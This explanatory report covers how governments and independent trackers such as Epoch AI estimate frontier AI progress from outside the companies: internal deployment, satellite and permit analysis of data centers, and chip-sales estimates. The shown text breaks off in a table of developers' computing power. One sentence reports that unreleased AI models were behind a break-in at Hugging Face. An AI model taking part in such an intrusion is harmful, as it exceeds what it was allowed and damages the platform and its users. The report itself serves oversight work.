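# Government and independent monitoring of frontier AI progress from outside the companies

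## What outside monitoring is and how to judge it

Outside monitoring of AI means estimating how far a frontier developer has progressed, using evidence that can be gathered without the developer's agreement. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Governments have long tried to monitor other countries' covert weapons programs in much the same way. AI is harder to observe because a company can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone outside that it exists.

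An internal model is one that a developer has trained, and may use itself, but has not released. Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In the 2026 study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of them had expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% had expected a public release.

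The delay before outsiders learn about a new model has varied a lot. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, recalls that OpenAI finished the main training phase of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. But Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally. Buck, who hears the industry's gossip, guesses that a job inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. An ordinary government official is probably further behind. Buck also expected the gap to shrink while companies race to market, and to widen if one of them pulls far enough ahead to stop worrying about releases.

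### Why internal use leaves few traces

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. The system is past the experimental stage and does real work. When a company releases a model publicly, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, whether or not the company wants them to. Outsiders can't examine an internally deployed model this way, so they learn only what the company decides to tell them.

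Kwon and Casper reviewed four frameworks that legislators enacted or proposed in 2025, in the European Union, California, New York and the US Congress, and found three gaps. One is in scope, because the texts often leave unclear whether internal use triggers any duty. Another is in timing. A released product has versions and dates, but staff can retrain an internal model continuously, give it new tools and connect it to other systems, so there may be no particular day on which it went from experiment to operation. This makes the transition difficult both to regulate and to detect.

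The remaining gap is information, and it matters most here. Under the proposed federal bill, officials could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but they would first have to know which developer to ask. To work that out, they would need facts such as how much computing power went into a model and what the model can do, which they could not compel a developer to disclose until they had established that the law applies. New York's registration duty helps to identify the developers, but not the models they run.

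Models deployed only inside a company still leave traces outside it, though these tend to appear long before the model or some time after it. Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment generates no external signals is therefore too strong if taken literally, but they mean market signals. Training a large model still takes buildings and electricity, and internal models sometimes turn up in public. Mills points out that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

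### The chain of evidence

It helps to consider each step from money to finished capability and ask what an outsider could observe there. An indicator is any observable sign that changes the estimate of a developer's progress, such as new cooling equipment or a sudden jump in a test score.

| Link | Possible indicators | View from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power | Construction, permits, cooling equipment | Good, though the purpose of a site may be unclear |
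| Chips | Sales, shipments, rentals | Partial; mostly estimates |
| Money and staff | Investment, job advertisements, departures | Partial |
| The model itself | Test scores, internal uses, share of computing power | Almost none without the developer, a leak or espionage |
| Releases and papers | Products, published results, proofs | Good, from the day of publication |
| Incidents | Break-ins, accidents, misuse | Patchy and often late |

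Outside monitors can see the inputs and outputs of AI development most clearly. On inputs, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper on policing an international agreement, says that only data centers and chips have a notable physical footprint, and that AI research needs relatively few chips. Satellites can't photograph a new training method, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), their images can show a data center going up but are unlikely to show whether it is for AI.

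Proposals for finding hidden facilities still rely heavily on what is visible from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring power consumption, but only two include tracking where researchers work. These proposals are meant to detect treaty violations, which is a narrower task than tracking AI progress. Finding a secret facility would not show what the model inside it can do.

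Outsiders know very little about the middle of the chain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose basic facts, such as whether an internal model is related to the public one, what share of the company's internal AI use runs on it, and whether it works unsupervised for minutes or for days. No outsider could supply these facts for most internal models.

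Released models show the minimum a developer can do, but the developer may deliberately release models much weaker than its best. One participant in the study of researchers' views expected companies to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning smaller models trained on the large one's outputs. Testing only the smaller models would reveal little about the large one.

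### Who does the watching

Four groups work on the problem, and they look at different links.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments and recruit informants, which gives them the only realistic route to the middle of the chain when a developer refuses to talk. The largest is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and collects signals intelligence. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency also examines American companies' unreleased models, and does so more thoroughly than the public knows.

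AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) lists others in Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France, along with the EU's AI Office. Their strength is hands-on testing, but they usually need the developer's consent to test anything unreleased.

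Independent trackers are research groups outside government that collect public data on models, chips and data centers. The best known is Epoch AI. Much of the trackers' work is open-source intelligence (unrelated to open-source software), which means analyzing publicly or commercially available material such as permits, satellite images, papers and job advertisements. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement, so a database that dates models by publication lags behind training by that long.

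Think-tank observatories track AI more broadly and over longer periods. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington and the AI Index at Stanford University count publications, compare countries and report on trends. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a similar AI Policy Observatory. These groups are better suited to detecting growth across a field than a recent leap by one company.

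### Independent and cooperation-dependent evidence

Suppose a developer builds a data center and trains a model in it. One analyst buys a satellite photograph, counts the cooling units on the roof and estimates how much power the site can use. The developer phones a second analyst to say that the new model has passed a difficult biology test. The second analyst has learned far more, but the developer chose the test and the day and could have said nothing, while the first analyst didn't need anyone's permission to get the photograph.

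The photograph is independent evidence, whereas the second analyst's evidence is cooperation-dependent. Cooperation-dependent evidence is information that reaches a monitor because the developer grants access, reports it or has a legal duty to report it. Even legally required disclosures belong in this category, since the developer still writes the report.

The distinction matters because monitors most need cooperation from developers with something to hide and from rival states' projects, which are the least likely to give it. It also affects how much weight a warning deserves. If two agencies raise the same alarm after hearing from the same company, their warnings count as one piece of evidence. In December 2026, US agencies warned of AI-discovered weaknesses in some current encryption, but they were relaying what AI companies had disclosed to them, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported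 in *Feds* and Anthropic (2026) confirmed.

Some cases are harder to classify. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, predicted in a statement that AI would transform hacking and defense, and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop observed that the statement, which appears in NSA's *News & Highlights*, does not specifically cite secret sources. The agencies may have had some, but readers cannot tell, so they cannot count the statement as independent confirmation.

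Gossip is just as mixed. Buck describes some company researchers who share only what their employer would approve of, and others who occasionally let slip what seem to be real secrets. Only the slips are independent evidence, even if both kinds of remark come up in the same conversation.

### The 2021 proposal

The case for making AI monitoring a regular function of government predates most of the models in question. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, made it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They noted that governments routinely tracked inflation and road traffic but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts. As a result, facial recognition and deepfakes reached the public before officials had thought about them.

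They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to detect changes. They wanted two kinds of things to be measured and monitored.

The first was AI systems already in use. Whittlestone and Clark took the testing of facial recognition as their model. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from five companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and a year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results to be produced continuously instead of through occasional audits.

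The second was new capabilities. Governments could count papers by field, follow scores on standard benchmarks, and track inputs: computing power, data, funding and research networks. Inputs, they argued, might give earlier warning than scores. Using more computing power to train language models had improved performance fairly predictably, so a government that knew who was using a lot of it would know who was likely to have a powerful system next. Much of today's counting of chips and data centers follows this reasoning.

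Early warning was one of several uses they had in mind for monitoring, along with checking compliance with regulation and directing research funds. They wanted governments to be responsible for the core of the work, because bodies such as CSET, the OECD observatory and the AI Index lacked government-level access to data, and some might not last. Without public investment, they predicted, officials would keep being surprised and would legislate in a hurry, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests.

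A footnote in the paper, which now looks more important than it did at the time, says that governments would analyze what is commercially available and would not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer gets. The paper allows for classified data and confidential exchanges with industry on security matters, but its proposal is still almost entirely outside monitoring. Relying on public information had few drawbacks in 2021, when the paper could reasonably claim that the next important technologies were already visible in published research. That assumption fails when a company has an internal model that nobody has written a paper about. The advice to watch inputs has proved more useful than the advice to watch benchmarks, because a developer can withhold a test score more easily than it can hide a power station.

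### Four questions for any monitor

A capability surprise is a gain in AI capability that responsible officials or leading trackers had not expected by the time it happened. Monitoring is meant to make such surprises rarer, and whether a given monitor helps depends on four things.

One way to judge a monitor is by its lead time, the time between its first warning and the moment the capability becomes public or somebody uses it. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so any claim about lead time has to specify which of those two moments was used. Suppose a company's staff have used a model for three months when the company releases it, and a tracker gave warning one month before the release. The lead time was one month for the public, but the warning came two months after staff began using the model, too late to prevent anything that went wrong inside the company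 during those two months.

One test of an outside monitor is whether it independently learned the fact behind its warning. Checking this requires tracing the warning back to its source, which official statements seldom make easy. A monitor that relays what a company told it may still be useful, but it would have had nothing to relay if the company had stayed silent.

Monitors that warn earlier usually raise more false alarms, which are warnings of a capability gain that did not happen. An analyst who predicts a breakthrough whenever construction starts on a data center will never miss one, but many of those predictions will be wrong. Even a good monitor will raise many false alarms if real leaps are rare. If 10 of 100 three-month periods contain a leap, a monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly sounds the alarm in a fifth of the 90 quiet periods will issue 27 warnings, of which 18 are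 false. When a predicted capability never appears in public, the monitor may have been wrong, or the developer may have kept the model internal, so some apparent false alarms will be impossible to score for years.

The last question is whether the warning reached anyone able to act on it. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that the natural way for their own proposal to fail was for a government to set up a measurement body with no real connection to decision-makers. Trackers publish for everyone, but that does not guarantee that a minister or a network administrator reads them. Intelligence agencies have the opposite problem, because their findings reach officials but may go no further. The NSA does seem to reach people with power over releases. VandeHei reported that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models, while keeping this scrutiny largely out of public view. Hospitals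 and banks that would have to defend themselves against the same capabilities do not receive those findings.

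## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Data centers are the easiest part of AI development to see. Epoch AI runs a public database that tries to measure the largest ones. In early December 2026, the database listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. When the database opened thirteen months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered only 13 sites, all in the United States.

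Satellite photographs are only part of the database's evidence, and its estimates depend on companies' own statements more than readers might expect.

### Finding a site and recognizing it

The analysts first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Amazon data centers in Mississippi, which the analysts learned about from the New York Times. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they searched Google Earth until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the analysts also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident.

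Analysts usually use satellite images to confirm tips about data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic to recognize. A site that nobody has announced, reported or leaked could therefore stay out of the database for a long time.

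From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI relies on three features that together set a modern AI data center apart:

- **Cooling equipment.** The chips produce so much heat that the equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in long boxes, arranged in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
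- **A substation.** This connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China a building often covers everything but the cables.

How much an analyst can identify depends on the image resolution. The Federation of American Scientists puts the minimum for recognizing such features at 50 centimeters per pixel, and counting the small fans on some cooling units requires 30 centimeters or better. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of only 10 meters, but their images are free, frequent, and detailed enough to show when a company cleared the land and when the roofs went on.

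Permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and local governments often publish the applications online. An application lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough backup to power the whole site at peak demand, and when they do, adding up the generators' capacities gives a fair estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that this method is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers, where backup capacity can be much smaller than peak demand.

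Evidence from permits technically depends on the company's cooperation. But the company is telling an air quality regulator about diesel engines, which is very different from briefing an AI monitor, and analysts can compare the application with what the company later builds.

### From cooling units to electrical power

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Cooling capacity therefore limits how much computing equipment a site can run. Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas turn that into electrical power:

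IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from things other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the total energy a site uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The peak PUE in the formula is instead the most power the whole facility can draw divided by the most its computing equipment can draw. Unless they have better evidence, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power would need 120 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 140 MW at 1.4.

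One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat removal. The permit's figure therefore works out as follows:

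144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results are within 1% of each other, but both describe heat removal, and the building's computing power may be far lower. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the first formula would give between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the whole site, lists only 79 MW for each finished building. Part of the difference might come from spare towers or from how Google runs the towers, since the heat a tower can remove depends on its operating conditions. The permit shows that analysts can measure a cooling plant very well from orbit, but it is much weaker evidence about how many computers the plant serves.

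### From electrical power to chips

The next formula estimates how many chips the power could support:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of a single AI chip, which manufacturers publish. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. It is above 1 because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, the analysts replace the two overheads with a combined factor of 1.74.

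To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the number of 8-bit operations an H100 can theoretically perform each second. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that number, but the higher figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. As far as the analysts know, most frontier training runs don't use this shortcut.

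Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and holds non-Nvidia chips rated at 1,000 watts, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Dividing 100 million watts by 1,740 watts of IT power per chip gives about 57,500 chips. Together they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 116,000 H100-equivalents.

The analysts seldom know which chips a building contains. They usually infer the type from separate estimates of which companies own which chips, and assume that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. A wrong guess about the type can make the computing estimate badly wrong even if the power estimate is correct. At Omaha, the first and third buildings each have 79 MW of IT power, but the third opened more than two years later, presumably with newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the third has about 111,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 40,000 for the first. It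 lists a fifth building, due in 2028, at roughly 400,000 on the same amount of power.

Sometimes a company does disclose its chips, and then the calculation can run in the other direction:

IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI trusts this more than the cooling model, but it can seldom get the numbers, which are also the hardest for an outsider to check. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a database entry that listed 110,000 working Nvidia chips based partly on Elon Musk's tweets.

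### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had another reference value, such as an IT power estimate based on a count of chips, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggested that 80% of IT power estimates lie within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so when the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

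These results are good, but they somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The analysts reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model usually does better on the data used to tune it than on new cases. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, although the analysts haven't seen errors that large in practice.

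The best-documented site is Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle fills with chips for OpenAI. Epoch AI had six sources for the total facility power per building, some direct reports and others derived from the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that Crusoe, another company involved in the project, had earlier reported the same IT power per building. The agreement is reassuring, but Oracle and Crusoe are business partners, so their figures may well have the same origin. The cooling model showed that the companies' number was plausible.

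Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. For comparison, Epoch AI expects the entire site to reach about 2.3 GW of IT power when Microsoft finishes it in 2028. The analysts caught the mistake because the result was so implausible, and they might not have noticed it if the number had been believable.

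It is also hard to tell when a building has started operating. In images from 24 March 2026, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked finished, though there were fewer cars outside them than outside the first two. Four weeks later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the capacity of only two buildings. Based on the post, Epoch AI moved its estimated start date for the third and fourth buildings to late May. An analyst who relied on the buildings' appearance would have estimated that OpenAI had twice as much computing power at the site as it did.

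Forecasts are even less reliable. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, and the seventh opened around the beginning of November 2026, according to a later estimate in the database. Meta's Prometheus was forecast to pass 1 GW in May, but in early December Epoch AI listed it at 676 MW of IT power, or about 950 MW in total even at the higher PUE of 1.4. The forecast for Colossus 2 in Memphis was much more accurate. It was expected to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and it had nearly 1.5 million by December.

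Forecasting is hard in large part because companies change their plans. Permits are among the best guides to what a company intends, but construction can slow down or stop, and customers can withdraw. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* records that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

The database also covers only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 it included 46% of the capacity in operation worldwide, up from about 15% at its launch. The 90% interval around the 46% estimate is wide, from 30% to 79%, because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

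### Checking what companies claim

A satellite image can show that a company's public statement is wrong, even if it doesn't yield an exact power figure. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024, Khazna, a large data center builder in the region, announced a project with 20 halls of 5 MW each and said it had already broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site.

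In April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. Images from late May and June show foundation work still in progress, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but its April update gave December 2026 for the initial phase. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst who ignored the first announcement and assumed an ordinary building schedule would have made a closer estimate.

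xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to power its Colossus data center in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but an aerial photograph from a specially commissioned flight showed that there were 35 on the site by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

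An analyst working from the permit would have counted fewer than half the turbines. The study argues that satellites could also have found them, which seems likely since analysts counted the 12 that way, but in this case somebody living nearby had a reason to look. Local opponents of a data center may notice things that a monitor watching 99 sites will miss.

The study also infers the capacity of a substation at Colossus. Memphis's public utility had said that one of the site's substations would supply 150 MW. Another looks about the same size in the October image, so the study assigns it 150 MW too. The utility's plans give the same figure, but they had already been published in May, so the agreement illustrates the method without really testing it. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the same data center ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The study's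 author had earlier helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

### Horinger: the method in China

Chinese data centers are harder to measure with these methods. Huawei has been building one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia since October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site building by building, using seven high-resolution images, company statements, and other sources.

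The builders cleared three zones at once, but the analysts count only the two that later acquired enough cooling for AI work. To decide whether a finished building was running, they looked for colored smears around its fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so only moving blades leave a smear. They also saw condensed water vapor above some of the towers at Building 1 in March 2026 and parked cars in front of Building 4 in May.

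| Date | Signs that a building was running | Site's IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1: finished, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4: finished, fans turning, cars outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5: finished, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The analysts estimated that Building 2 would open in late December 2026. According to a local government notice, it completed its acceptance filing around 23 September, and the analysts allowed three more months to install servers. Their forecast for Building 6 involves more guesswork. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and the analysts multiplied that by 76%, the reported occupancy of server racks in the district, to forecast how many it will contain in early 2028. According to one report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed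 this.

In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Colossus 2 has grown since, and on December's figures the share is about 5.5%. But Horinger has almost 14% of Colossus 2's IT power. Its share of computing capacity is lower because of its chips, which the analysts believe are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. These do far less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. The analysts infer which chips Horinger uses from what Huawei sells and has available. Satellite images of the roof would not show whether Huawei had supplied better ones.

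Horinger is also a favorable case because it is linked by name to Huawei. Another data center in Inner Mongolia, belonging to the Chinese operator VNET, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as "possibly" owning and using the chips. Anyone estimating ByteDance's progress would most need to know whether it does.

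### What images cannot show

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI's computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are all hard to determine from them. The Federation replies that images can still confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

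Later results have weakened the point about power. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 1,000 MW one. But the estimate is of capacity, and Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because machines stand idle or need maintenance. Heim and Pilz were right about the chips. Analysts work around the problem by using sales data and company statements instead of the images. Satellite images reveal the most about a data center's interior before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand.

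Cooling helps distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, as it did at Horinger, but other industries also use large amounts of power. *How to Catch a GPU* cites 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW, the largest of which has a capacity of 500 MW.

Even at well-studied sites, it can be unclear which companies use the computing power. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs, often under secret arrangements. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users for that data center: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, which competes with SpaceXAI. An analyst who assigned all of its chips to the owner would overestimate SpaceXAI's computing power and underestimate Anthropic's. Epoch AI's database marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative.

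Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing. The same building can be used to train a new model, run experiments or answer chatbot users. A company could finish training an internal model and start another without any visible change to the site.

The method also doesn't work for some building designs. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The analysts expect such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

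Small sites are a bigger problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which *How to Catch a GPU* considers a probable undercount. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and at that size a site's power use looks the same as that of a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose such a project. Those methods depend on insiders or on companies following rules.

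### Heat as a further clue

Thermal cameras could help show whether a finished data center is running. A working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling run continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates thermal imaging from satellites as highly feasible within a year. Epoch AI already uses some thermal and video footage from drones, which also helps identify cooling equipment. But the drones have to fly near the site, which rules out most of the places monitors know least about.

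Commercial thermal imaging from orbit is still new. SatVu, a London company, used its HotSat-1 satellite to image a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, but the camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the replacement launched on 30 March 2026 and has a resolution of 3.5 meters, probably enough to pick out warm roofs, chillers and substations. The Federation lists its use on data centers as a subject for future research. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes the Rockdale site visibly losing heat to its surroundings. An AI data center would also do this, so heat can show that computers are running but not what they are computing.

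### What it costs

Monitoring data centers with commercial satellite images is cheap. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The database entries for Abilene and Omaha list five such images each. Five images for each of the 99 sites, at $1,000 per image, would cost about half a million dollars. The same amount would buy about 13 kilowatts of data center capacity by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

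Staff are probably the larger expense, since someone has to identify each building's cooling units, look up its permits and check it again a few months later. The work doesn't seem to require many people. Epoch AI's September 2026 post announcing the project's expansion lists three authors, though others may have worked on the project. The Federation's study was written by one person on a fellowship, a trained imagery analyst with years of professional experience. The study warns that newcomers may find the images hard to interpret.

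## Counting chips and estimating training compute

Analysts can also count AI chips when they are sold, without finding the buildings that house them. A few companies design nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, and most of these companies publish quarterly accounts. Nvidia's accounts matter most because its chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia must report its earnings to shareholders, so analysts can get this information without the cooperation of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

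### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales of each chip model with a simple division:

Chips sold = revenue from AI computing hardware × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and its executives often indicate on earnings calls which chip models are selling. Prices are less certain, with reports for the H100 ranging from about $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the year, the buyer and whether the figure includes the rest of the server. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, so $10 billion of revenue could mean 312,500 to 400,000 chips.

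Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates were slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, which is good accuracy for a method that depends on guessing prices.

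Amazon's and Google's chips are harder to count because the companies design them mainly for their own data centers. For Google, Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and estimates their price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it first extrapolated from two large data centers and estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times that figure, probably because the two sites held a larger share of Amazon's chips than the analysts had assumed.

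### From chips to owners

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by customer, but it says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. Keeping it there for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to 13%. It kept Microsoft at 21% and gave Amazon and Google about 9% each and Oracle 7–8%.

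Large customers also get discounts, so their share of the chips is bigger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the correction is:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a 10% discount, large customers get about 6% more chips than their revenue share suggests.

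Epoch AI runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain number from a plausible range, and reports the middle 90% of the results. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Chips Google designed itself make up almost 4 million of these, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The five big American companies together own 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024, and Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

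The ranges are much narrower where a company discloses more. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has told investors how many it has installed and how much power its data centers can supply. Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's total at 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000. At typical rental prices, the chips in operation should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion.

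These ranges don't cover ordinary mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. This had made the world total about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, too high, an error larger than all the chips CoreWeave owns.

### From owners to developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of how much five developers were using in December 2025.

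| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
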